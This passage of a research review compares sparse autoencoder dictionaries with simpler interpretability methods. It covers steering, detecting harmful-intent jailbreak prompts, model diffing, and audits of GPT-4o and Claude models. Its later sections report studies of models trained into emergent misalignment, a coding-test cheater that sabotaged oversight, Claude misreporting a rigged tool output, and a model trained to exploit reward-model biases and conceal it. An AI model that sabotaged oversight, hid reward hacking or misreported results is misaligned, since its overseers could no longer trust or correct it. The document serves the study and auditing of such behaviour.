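A dictionary can beat a random control and still do worse than a simpler method. To check for this, researchers test the dictionary and the simpler method on the same task and compare the scores. The usual tasks are detecting a concept in text and steering a model towards it.

### AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested about a dozen methods on both tasks. They used the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers of each, with dictionaries from Gemma Scope. At each layer they sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of the dictionary's latents. This should favour the dictionaries, since every concept has a latent that supposedly represents it.

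The training data for each concept was 72 responses from GPT-4o mini that included the concept and 72 ordinary responses from Gemma. The test data also had harder negative examples, which used a related word in a different sense. For a concept about riverbanks, such an example might mention a savings bank.

The detection score is the AUROC, the chance that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

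The table gives averages over the four layers for the main methods. Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both tasks.

| Method | What it gets for each concept | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 144 labelled examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
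| Linear probe | 144 labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 144 labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | A description | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, latent chosen with examples | 144 labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 144 labelled examples | 0.914 | — |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | A description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Integrated gradients | 144 labelled examples | 0.426 | — |
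| Input times gradient | 144 labelled examples | 0.246 | — |
| LoRA | The 72 positive examples | — | 0.615 |

The two SAE rows use the same dictionaries and differ only in how Wu and colleagues chose the latent. Choosing latents by testing them on the labelled examples, rather than by their descriptions, removed about 90% of the gap in detection between the SAE and difference in means. The dictionaries therefore usually contained a latent that could detect the concept, but it often wasn't the one with the matching description. Wu and colleagues accept that the quality of the descriptions explains part of the poor result.

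Even with better descriptions, the dictionary would not be the best choice here. Anyone with 144 labelled examples can get a slightly better detector by subtracting two averages, without training a dictionary. Generating the examples cost less than a cent per concept, or roughly $130 for 16,000 concepts. However, the user has to name every concept in advance.

The detection test was also fairly easy. A word-counting method with no access to the model's activations scored 0.914. Reducing positive examples to about 1% of the test data hardly changed the ranking of the methods.

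### Why good detectors can steer badly

The linear probe was among the best detectors and one of the worst methods for steering. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation is $(c+n,\;n)$, where $c$ is the strength of the concept and $n$ is unrelated information that varies from token to token. The best detector is the direction $(1,-1)$, because subtracting the second coordinate from the first leaves exactly $c$. But strengthening the concept moves the activation along $(1,0)$. Steering along $(1,-1)$ also lowers the second coordinate, which disturbs the unrelated information.

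If $n$ has the same average with and without the concept, the difference in means points along $(1,0)$, which is the right direction for steering. This may be why difference in means steered better than the probe. An SAE uses its encoder directions for detection and its decoder directions for steering. Even so, choosing latents that detected better lowered the steering score slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

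### The gradient attribution scores

AxBench is unusual in testing dictionaries and attribution methods on the same task. For each concept, Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations, then used integrated gradients and input times gradient to give each token a share of the classifier's output. Both attribution methods scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

A score far below 0.5 is still informative. Reversing the ranking from input times gradient would give 0.754, higher than the 0.695 for the SAE with a latent chosen by description. Integrated gradients should also have done better in principle. Because it satisfies completeness, the sum of its token scores should detect the concept whenever the classifier can. The low result therefore probably depends on how the benchmark combined the token scores or treated their signs. The paper describes taking the highest token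 score in one place and the average in another.

The task also doesn't suit attribution. Attribution is meant to show which words made the classifier respond, whereas AxBench tests whether the passage contains the concept. A fairer test would check which method picks out words already marked as expressing the concept. AxBench didn't test Shapley values from masked passes, so it provides no evidence about them.

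### The 2026 reply on steering

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because it used the wrong latents and labels. They replaced Neuronpedia's descriptions with tags, such as "baseball", that people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well that share predicted each tag. Their matching score heavily penalises latents that are active on posts without the tag.

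They then discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that had little of the expected effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. To steer, they clamped the latent (set it to a fixed value), whereas the main AxBench test added the latent's direction to the activation. They tried 20 strengths for each latent on 20 instructions.

On Gemma-2-9B, the selected latents from several forums steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench (about 0.6 on that model), but prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions and got results close to the original ones, so their version of the test wasn't simply easier.

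Selecting latents seems to explain much of the gain. Latents that passed the selection steered better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia descriptions. Sparser dictionaries made little difference. Clamping probably doesn't explain it, because it did worse on average than adding when Wu and colleagues compared the two. The AxBench paper also describes choosing a separate strength for each concept, with fewer instructions, although Jørgensen and Hansen present choosing one for each latent as a change.

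The selected latents introduced their concepts nearly as reliably as prompts did. Steering still fell short of prompting, mostly because it damaged the rest of the response. When steered towards China and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model described the sights of Beijing. When steered with a latent for alcohol, it correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against drinking too much.

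The claim that SAEs match LoRA has two problems. First, the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the SAE scores come from the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the original concepts, which suggests that the tags are easier, so LoRA would probably have scored higher on them too. Second, keeping the 50 best pairs from a dictionary of 131,000 latents shows only that some latents steer well. A person who needs a particular concept may not find it among those 50. The same procedure also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

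Jørgensen and Hansen didn't retest AxBench's result on detection. The best available evidence on detection is still the SAE score of 0.917 in AxBench, where labelled examples were used to choose the latent.

Other work also found that the choice of latent matters. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) introduced the output score that Jørgensen and Hansen used as a filter. The score measures whether a latent promotes the words it would be expected to promote, and removing latents with low scores improved steering on both Gemma-2 models. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the latents most correlated with a behaviour is not the best strategy. Latents that pointed in a similar direction to a linear probe tended to steer about equally well, so a single concept may be spread over several usable latents.

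*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) adjusts many latents at once to steer responses towards six levels of thinking from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification used in education. Optimising sparse latents gave the best AxBench score on five of the six levels. The margin over optimising ordinary activations was often small, such as 0.950 against 0.907 on "Understand" and 1.399 against 1.389 on "Evaluate".

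### Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether dictionaries with higher interpretability scores are also more useful for steering. They compared 90 dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity, all with about 16,000 latents. They measured interpretability with automated interpretation and steering with the AxBench method.

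Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.298, where 1 means they agree on every pair of dictionaries, −1 means they disagree on every pair and 0 means there is no association. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable dictionary in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The association was strongest among the sparsest dictionaries, at 0.54 with about 50 active latents, and it disappeared or reversed in those with more than 500.

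Wang and colleagues then looked for the latents that steer best. They amplified one latent at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. A large change in either direction suggested a latent with a strong effect. Selecting latents this way raised the average steering scores more than the output score did:

| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
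|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the team tried several groups of latents for each dictionary and kept the group that steered best.

After selection, the association with interpretability fell to −0.069, effectively zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability and usefulness diverge most for the best steering latents. However, the −0.069 compares interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the final steering score. If selection doubled one dictionary's score from 0.10 to 0.20 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40, their percentage gains would be equal, but the second would still have twice the steering score.

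The experiment shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much a dictionary will benefit from better selection. It doesn't show whether the more interpretable dictionaries still steer better after that selection. Even the original association between interpretability and steering is too weak to justify choosing a dictionary for steering by its interpretability score alone.

### Harmful intent under new jailbreaks

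AxBench tested detection on text similar to the training examples. Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought dictionaries might do better on unfamiliar text. A linear probe can use any pattern in its training data, including accidental ones. A probe limited to a few dictionary latents might have to rely on concepts relevant to the task, which should still apply to unfamiliar text.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test of this idea on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The task was to recognise prompts in which the user wanted something harmful. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, instructions designed to get round a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text but asked only for something innocuous, such as a word count. The team trained probes on about 4,000 prompts with four types of jailbreak, then tested them on 3,850 prompts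 from other sources, with two new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks.

An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on prompts similar to the training data and above 0.999 on the new ones. A probe with a single latent couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 latents, a probe could fit the training data and classify similar prompts almost perfectly, but it did noticeably worse on the new ones, which is the opposite of what the team had predicted.

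One possible reason was that Gemma Scope's dictionaries had never been trained on the model's own conversations. Training them further on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new dictionaries entirely on chat data was no better.

Some of the remaining gap comes from information that the dictionary loses. Training linear probes on the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the original activations lowered the AUROC by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on the new ones, or 0.039 after the extra chat training.

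Smith and colleagues couldn't tell which other causes mattered. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would need many latents to represent it. The dictionary may instead lack some of the relevant latents or have learned them badly. It may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as meaningful ones, which would remove the expected advantage of using only a few latents.

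The dictionaries helped clean the data. One of the latents that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts in an early version of the dataset contained questions. Fixing such problems also improved the linear probe's training data, so the final comparison somewhat understates how useful the dictionaries were.

After these results and similar ones from other groups, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. They no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability, but thought SAEs would remain useful for some jobs, especially exploring unexplained behaviour. Google DeepMind continued to work on SAEs and released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

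### 113 probing tasks

It takes more than one task to show how often dictionaries help. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the key tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The five competing methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, used the original activations.

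The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to the five simpler methods would improve results. For each task, they picked the method with the best score on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with the five methods alone.

They then tried conditions in which a dictionary's ready-made concepts ought to be more helpful:

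- With as few as two training examples, adding SAE probes gave no average improvement.
- The same was true when one class made up as little as 5% of the data.
- With up to half the training labels flipped at random, a standard SAE probe showed no meaningful advantage over logistic regression.
- On eight tasks where the test text differed from the training text, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

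In one failure from the last group, a latent for mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, because it was inactive on the French phrase for "living room". Many latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries did respond to the same concept in several languages, but evidently a user can't assume this for any particular latent.

Widening the dictionaries, even to a million latents, made little difference to these probes, but having more active latents per token helped. Gao and colleagues had found that wider dictionaries usually contained a better single latent for a task. The two results are compatible because a probe with 16 or 128 latents can combine several that each capture part of a concept. In a comparison of eight SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B, newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

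Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can make a dictionary look useful. When SAE probes and ordinary probes both used only the last token, the SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each latent's highest activation across the text, but the ordinary probes were still limited to the last token. When the team added a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

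The results were similar for finding errors in datasets. One latent activated on ungrammatical text, and its activations seemed to conflict with the labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. Logistic regression also helped identify mislabelled sentences, although the latent was more accurate on the mislabelled examples.

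*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to keep pursuing sparse methods. A model can store concepts as directions even when no linear probe can read them accurately. For a fixed error, the number of dimensions needed for linear readout grows almost with the square of the number of concepts active at once. The paper also attributes SAEs' failures to their simple encoder, and recommends algorithms that search for the best sparse code for each activation. But the limit on linear readout can't explain why the SAE probes did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful intent, because the linear probe was already nearly perfect on unfamiliar prompts.

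### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these tests use dictionaries for the wrong job. In both detection and steering, the researcher names the concept beforehand, so it is easy to collect examples or write a prompt. A dictionary can't add information to the original activations and may lose some, so it has no obvious advantage. Peng, Movva and colleagues see its real strength as producing a list of concepts when the researcher doesn't know what to look for.

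One example is learning what makes people click on headlines. The method trains an SAE on representations of the headlines, picks the latents that best predict clicks, and asks a language model to describe them. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

Peng and colleagues add that errors do less harm when researchers use latents to find ideas to test. If a latent for "surprise" misses some surprising headlines, a detector built on it will miss them too. But a researcher who only wants the idea can label the headlines another way and test whether surprise predicts clicks.

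A fair test of this argument needs a competing method that can also find unknown concepts. One suitable task is *model diffing*, the search for unknown differences in behaviour between two models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared an SAE method with two methods in which a language model reads pairs of responses and proposes differences. The SAE method found larger differences at lower cost.

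In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) improved both kinds of method and repeated the comparison. In their SAE method, a separate language model with a dictionary processes the responses of both models, and the latents whose frequencies differ most become hypotheses. In the baseline, a language model lists differences between paired responses, and a program groups the ones that recur. Both methods used responses to 1,000 real user prompts, and the researchers tested the hypotheses on another 500 prompts.

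The two methods were about equally accurate and interesting overall, but they noticed different things:

| Models compared | Found by both methods | Difference between the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice | Only the baseline found that responses had shrunk from 496 to 68 tokens on average |
| Gemma-2-9B before and after training to assume the user is female | Shorter, less detailed responses | Neither found the assumption about gender |
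| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables in the preview version | Only the SAE method directly identified more mathematical notation |

The SAE method's descriptions tended to be more literal than the baseline's. For the Gemini models, the baseline reported that the preview version used tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. Both descriptions were right, since the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

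These results are mixed evidence for Peng and colleagues. Dictionaries did much better at finding unknown differences than at most of the earlier tasks, where they usually did worse than simpler methods. But they only tied with a language model that read the responses, and their earlier lead disappeared once the baseline improved, much as it did in the probing tests. Kantamneni and colleagues also got similar results from logistic regression when looking for accidental patterns in datasets, which is another search for something unknown.

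The comparison leaves out what may be a dictionary's main advantage, its use of the model's internal activations. Both methods used only the models' responses, which rarely showed the assumption about gender. Kempf and colleagues think the activations might have revealed it. Their scoring also covers only the differences that a method reports, so it can't show how many the method missed. Audits of production models use internal activations, but they rarely include a controlled comparison with other methods.

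### An experiment on larger models

Nearly all of these tests used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The Gemini comparison involved a commercial model, but the dictionary came from the separate model that read the responses. The results therefore can't show whether dictionaries do better or worse against simpler methods as models approach the largest sizes.

AxBench allows a rough comparison between two model sizes. The average steering score for prompting rose from 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter one, while the SAE score stayed at about 0.16. The average SAE detection score fell from 0.75 to 0.65 when latents were chosen by description, but stayed at 0.92 when they were chosen by examples. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the layers and dictionary widths also differed.

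A better experiment could start with the five sizes of Gemma 3 that Gemma Scope 2 covers and give each model the same tasks. Some tasks would test detection on unfamiliar text and would have to be hard enough that a linear probe doesn't already score 0.999. Others would test steering with concepts chosen without looking at the dictionary.

To test how well each method finds unknown concepts, one team would train hidden behaviours into each model, including some that rarely affect its responses. A second team, which didn't know the behaviours, would search for them using dictionaries, probes and comparisons of responses, with the same compute and working time for each method. Since the first team would have a full list, the score could count missed behaviours as well as false alarms. A separate task could test how well Shapley attribution finds the words in a prompt that trigger a behaviour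 the team already knows about.

Dictionary width would need to vary separately from model size, because larger models seem to need more latents. One set of dictionaries should keep the same width across models, while another should widen in proportion to the model's parameter count. Each width would also need a frozen control and several training runs, so that luck in one run isn't mistaken for a trend.

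The researchers would then use the five results to predict the gap between dictionaries and the best simpler method on a much larger model, and publish the prediction before testing it. Kimi K2 Thinking is a realistic candidate because Goodfire has collected activations for 3 billion tokens from one of its layers. If these activations have 7,168 dimensions, like those of DeepSeek R1, training a dictionary with a million latents on them would take about $2.7 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or roughly 190 hours on the chip assumed in the break-even example.

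A prediction could fail because of the change in model family, since Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model and Gemma 3 is not. Running the same tasks on the 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in Qwen-Scope would help distinguish this effect from that of size.

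## Use in investigations of large models and large datasets

The benchmarks in the previous section mostly used small models and tasks chosen in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic have also used dictionaries to investigate unexpected behaviour in their own commercial models. These investigations are closer to the intended use of dictionaries, but they seldom include the controls that benchmarks have.

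### Persona latents in GPT-4o

In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with 6,000 examples of bad advice on a single subject, such as health or car maintenance. They then used a feature dictionary to look for the cause.

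OpenAI had trained this dictionary on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. It has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active on each token, and it learned from 136 billion tokens of ordinary text. Wang and colleagues applied it unchanged to the chat versions of the model, in four steps:

1. They ran the original model and the misaligned ones on 44 test prompts and measured how much each latent's average activation had risen.
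2. They kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases.
3. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 and measured how often it gave misaligned responses. For the 40 strongest, they looked for the highest steering strength that kept incoherence at or below 10%.
4. They took the ten latents with the largest effect, checked that steering against them made the misaligned models behave better, and read the texts on which they were most active.

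The most powerful latent ranked tenth by increase in activation. In ordinary text it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" latent. Steering GPT-4o with it raised the misalignment score from 0% to 57%. Several of the other nine latents were related to sarcasm. According to the team, the model learns many characters during pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice.

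The toxic persona latent separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiment. It also became more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests, although that model scored 0% for misalignment. In another test, the cheating model sabotaged oversight in 46% of cases, compared with 23% for a version trained on honest solutions. But the latent was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written answers, even though some of these models gave misaligned and rather garbled responses. It seems to detect one kind of misalignment rather than all kinds.

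Wang and colleagues report that they made faster progress with the dictionary than with simpler ways of finding directions, but they give no measurements. They also cite another group that found a direction that could cause or suppress misalignment without a dictionary, by taking the difference between average activations on aligned and misaligned responses. The dictionary went further by separating several directions and giving each a readable description. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, which required neither method, cut its misalignment score from 17.7% to 0.1%.

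The team also describes the case as relatively straightforward. They already knew about the behaviour, a language model could grade it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the relevant latents were likely to stand out.

A follow-up post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 latents whose activity had fallen most. The latent with the largest fall is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's response. Increasing its activity again brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. Many of the latents that could repair the misaligned models did little harm when suppressed in the original model, so losing the helpful persona is probably not enough to produce a malicious one.

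### Ranking two million latents by attribution

Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves. The comparison can also pick out latents that became more active but did not cause the misbehavior. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) replaced this comparison with gradient attribution, which needs only the misbehaving model.

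They start with a prompt that sometimes leads to the behaviour and sometimes doesn't. Call a completion with the behaviour $C$ and one without it $C'$. Let $L$ be the model's loss on $C$, which is low when the model considers $C$ likely. The activation at prompt token $t$ is $a_t$, the average activation over many prompts is $\bar a$, and latent $i$ has the decoder direction $d_i$, with length 1. The direct test of a latent replaces the activation's component along $d_i$ with its average value and measures the change in loss (writing $L(a)$ for the loss when the activation at token $t$ is $a$):

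$$\Delta_{i,t} = L\bigl(a_t - [(a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i]\,d_i\bigr) - L(a_t).$$

If the loss goes up, $C$ has become less likely, so the latent had been contributing to it. But every latent needs its own run of the model for each completion. With 2 million latents and the 70 completions in the first case study, that would be 140 million runs, even if each run removed a latent from all the tokens at once.

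A first-order Taylor expansion avoids these runs by assuming that the loss changes along a straight line. The change is then the slope multiplied by the distance. If $g_t$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a_t$, the slope along the latent's direction is $g_t\cdot d_i$. The replacement moves the activation by $-(a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i$ along that direction, so

$$\Delta_{i,t} \approx \delta_{i,t} = -(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr).$$

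One forward and one backward pass give the gradients at every token, after which each latent needs only two dot products per token. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average $\delta_{i,t}$ over the prompt's tokens, subtract the same average for $C'$, and average the difference over many pairs of completions.

The activations on the prompt are the same for both completions because a language model processes text from left to right, so only the gradients differ. The table shows invented values for three latents at one token.

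| Latent | Activation above average | Slope for $C$ | Attribution for $C$ | Slope for $C'$ | Attribution for $C'$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

Latent 3 is the most active, but it makes both completions more likely by the same amount, as a latent for the prompt's topic might. Latent 2 has the steepest slopes, so it might be the best for steering, but it is no more active than usual, so it can't explain why the model wrote $C$. Latent 1 is the only one with a positive score. By this estimate, it multiplies the odds of $C$ relative to $C'$ by about 1.8 ($e^{0.6}$).

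The approximation fails when the slope changes a lot between the latent's actual value and its average. Suppose the probability of $C$ follows an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve, and a latent raises the curve's input from 0 to 6, increasing the probability from 50% to 99.8%. Removing the latent would increase the loss by 0.69, but the curve is nearly flat at 6, so the estimate is only 0.015. The method can therefore miss a latent that has made the behaviour almost certain. Integrated gradients would reduce this error but take more passes.

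The scores have two other sources of error. If either of two latents is enough to produce the behaviour, removing one changes little, and both get low scores. Shapley values would split the credit between them, but computing them would take far more runs. The formula also uses the activation's component along the decoder direction instead of the latent's value from the encoder, so a latent that is switched off can get credit because its direction overlaps with that of an active latent.

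### One latent behind two behaviours

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the method on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions from it. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they collected 148 pairs from it. For each model, they selected the 100 latents with the highest attribution scores and the 100 with the largest activation differences from a separate, well-behaved model. They then steered the model with each of these latents and had GPT-5 grade the new completions.

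In both cases, more of the latents chosen by attribution could steer a model towards or away from the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The comparison is useful because both lists had the same length and the steering test was separate from the ranking. The result supports attribution as a way to choose latents. Because both lists came from the same dictionary, it does not show whether the dictionary did better than a direction found by subtracting one average from another.

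The same latent came first in both case studies and was the strongest for steering, raising misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%. The texts that activated it most were mainly heated political arguments, while steering with it produced aggressive, inflammatory writing. The team named it the "provocative" feature. A label based only on the activating texts would probably have been about politics, and someone searching the labels for a cause of flattery might well have skipped it.

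Scores can be averaged across prompts because a latent has the same direction in every prompt. For example, latent 1's score at the fifth token of one prompt can be averaged with its score at the ninetieth token of another. Input words can't be matched in this way, because the fifth word of one prompt has no counterpart in the next, and even a repeated word such as "not" can have a different function in each sentence. Averaging over 148 pairs would reduce independent random errors by a factor of about 12, but it can't remove a systematic error such as the flat curve.

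In this procedure, the dictionary provides units that recur across prompts, and attribution narrows 2 million of them to a list short enough to test by steering. Applying attribution to the words of the prompt would instead have shown which words made the misaligned completion more likely.

### Dictionaries in Claude's safety audits

Anthropic uses similar tools when it examines new models before release. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6, the company trained an SAE about two thirds of the way through the model, on a snapshot from the middle of post-training. It checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, so it didn't have to train a new dictionary each time the model changed.

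One investigation began when Claude misreported the output of a tool. The correct answer to a calculation was 491, but testers had rigged the tool to return 492, and Claude told the user that it had returned 491. Latents related to bugs and deception were active, which raised the possibility that Claude was deliberately misleading the user.

The team then computed an attribution graph, which estimates how latents at one layer affect later latents and the output. The graph suggested that Claude had worked out the answer while reading the question, and that a latent for "ends in 91" from that calculation outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. Latents for deception did activate, but on tokens after the false report. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't planned to deceive anyone, although it seemed to recognise afterwards that its report was misleading. Without the graph,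 a list of active latents would have supported the wrong explanation.

In another case, early versions of the model answered English prompts in other languages. One user wrote about drinking vodka late at night and got a reply in Russian. A latent for Russia had become active on the word "next", several words before "vodka", so "vodka" wasn't what first suggested the language. The team later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

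Anthropic continued to combine dictionaries with attribution on its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods, reports that Anthropic used an SAE at a similar depth and found the causally important latents with gradient attribution. Its examples include latents for strategic manipulation, security bypasses and guilt over wrongdoing.

These cases show that dictionaries can help with very large models, but they can't show how often. If a laboratory examined 50 puzzling transcripts and published only the three in which latents helped explain the behavior, its success rate would be 6%, but readers would see only the successes. The reports also don't show what an investigator would have found in the same time with linear probes or by varying the prompt. The same is true of Goodfire's steering of Kimi K2. In the Claude cases, several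 methods agreed, which makes the explanations more credible, but the methods often use the same activations and could share an error.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. The company had tried various workarounds "with varying degrees of success" and still found the work unwieldy.

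### Tools that describe activations in words

One response is to skip the latents and have a language model describe the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model being studied. The first turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that allow a better reconstruction. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can describe anything, whereas an SAE is limited to a fixed list of latents. The paper's NLAs reached an explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8.

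Unlike case reports, the paper includes a controlled test. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the *reward models* that score responses during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Its odd habits included putting chocolate in recipes. An AI agent then had to discover the common motive behind the habits, using different sets of tools in different runs.

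According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help in any condition. The agents found latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting a reward model.

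The comparison slightly favored the NLA. Both tools were trained on generic text that didn't mention the supposed biases, but the NLA started as a copy of the altered Claude, which had already been trained on text about them. The SAE learned only from the generic text. In earlier experiments, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the altered model. The result therefore fits the pattern from Claude 3 Sonnet, where dictionaries lacked latents for concepts that were rare in their training data. This dependence on training data is still a practical handicap, since an auditor may not know which data to include.

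The output of an NLA at a later layer didn't mention reward models, and NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of habits that agents found. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often found the incriminating documents almost immediately, and an NLA didn't help them.

NLAs also take far more compute to run. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, this takes about $8 \times 10^{12}$ operations, roughly 7,500 times as many as encoding the activation with 131,072 latents. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training an NLA for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, after an initial stage of supervised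 training.

NLA descriptions also often contain invented details, such as quotations that don't appear in the text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims were more reliable when they described broad themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred over several tokens. Invented claims about the model's reasoning are harder to catch than those about the text, which readers can easily check. An SAE's encoder is a simple calculation, which leaves less room for invention, though its labels can mislead in other ways.

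In work published up to mid-2026, NLAs had not replaced dictionaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call them a complement to existing methods, and used latents and attribution graphs to check the NLAs' descriptions. Attribution graphs need separate units to connect, which a paragraph of text doesn't provide. They rule out NLAs for monitoring every token of a large training run, and suggest that SAEs or linear probes might work. NLAs do seem to have replaced dictionaries for some exploratory work, since an investigator with a short transcript and no hypothesis can read the descriptions.

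### One set of latents per turn

A different response to the flood of latents is to make the dictionary coarser. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and train an ordinary SAE on the averages:

$$\bar x = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} x_t ,$$

where $T$ is the set of tokens in the turn. However long the turn is, the dictionary describes it with about the same number of latents, 128 in these experiments.

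Averaging over tokens favours properties that persist. In a turn of 100 tokens, a latent for tone with strength 1 on every token still averages 1, while a latent for one particular word with strength 5 on two tokens averages 0.1. This is a drawback for safety work, because the signal from a single deceptive sentence in a long response would also shrink.

Der and colleagues trained the dictionaries on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with 32,768 latents. One pass over 1.6 million turns took about six GPU-hours. In one example, the model claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the correct answer is 88). The ordinary dictionary's latents were about digits and numerical reasoning, while the turn-averaged dictionary had a latent for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle. The example would be more convincing if a comparison with a correct answer showed that the latent responds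 to the mistake and not just to the puzzle.

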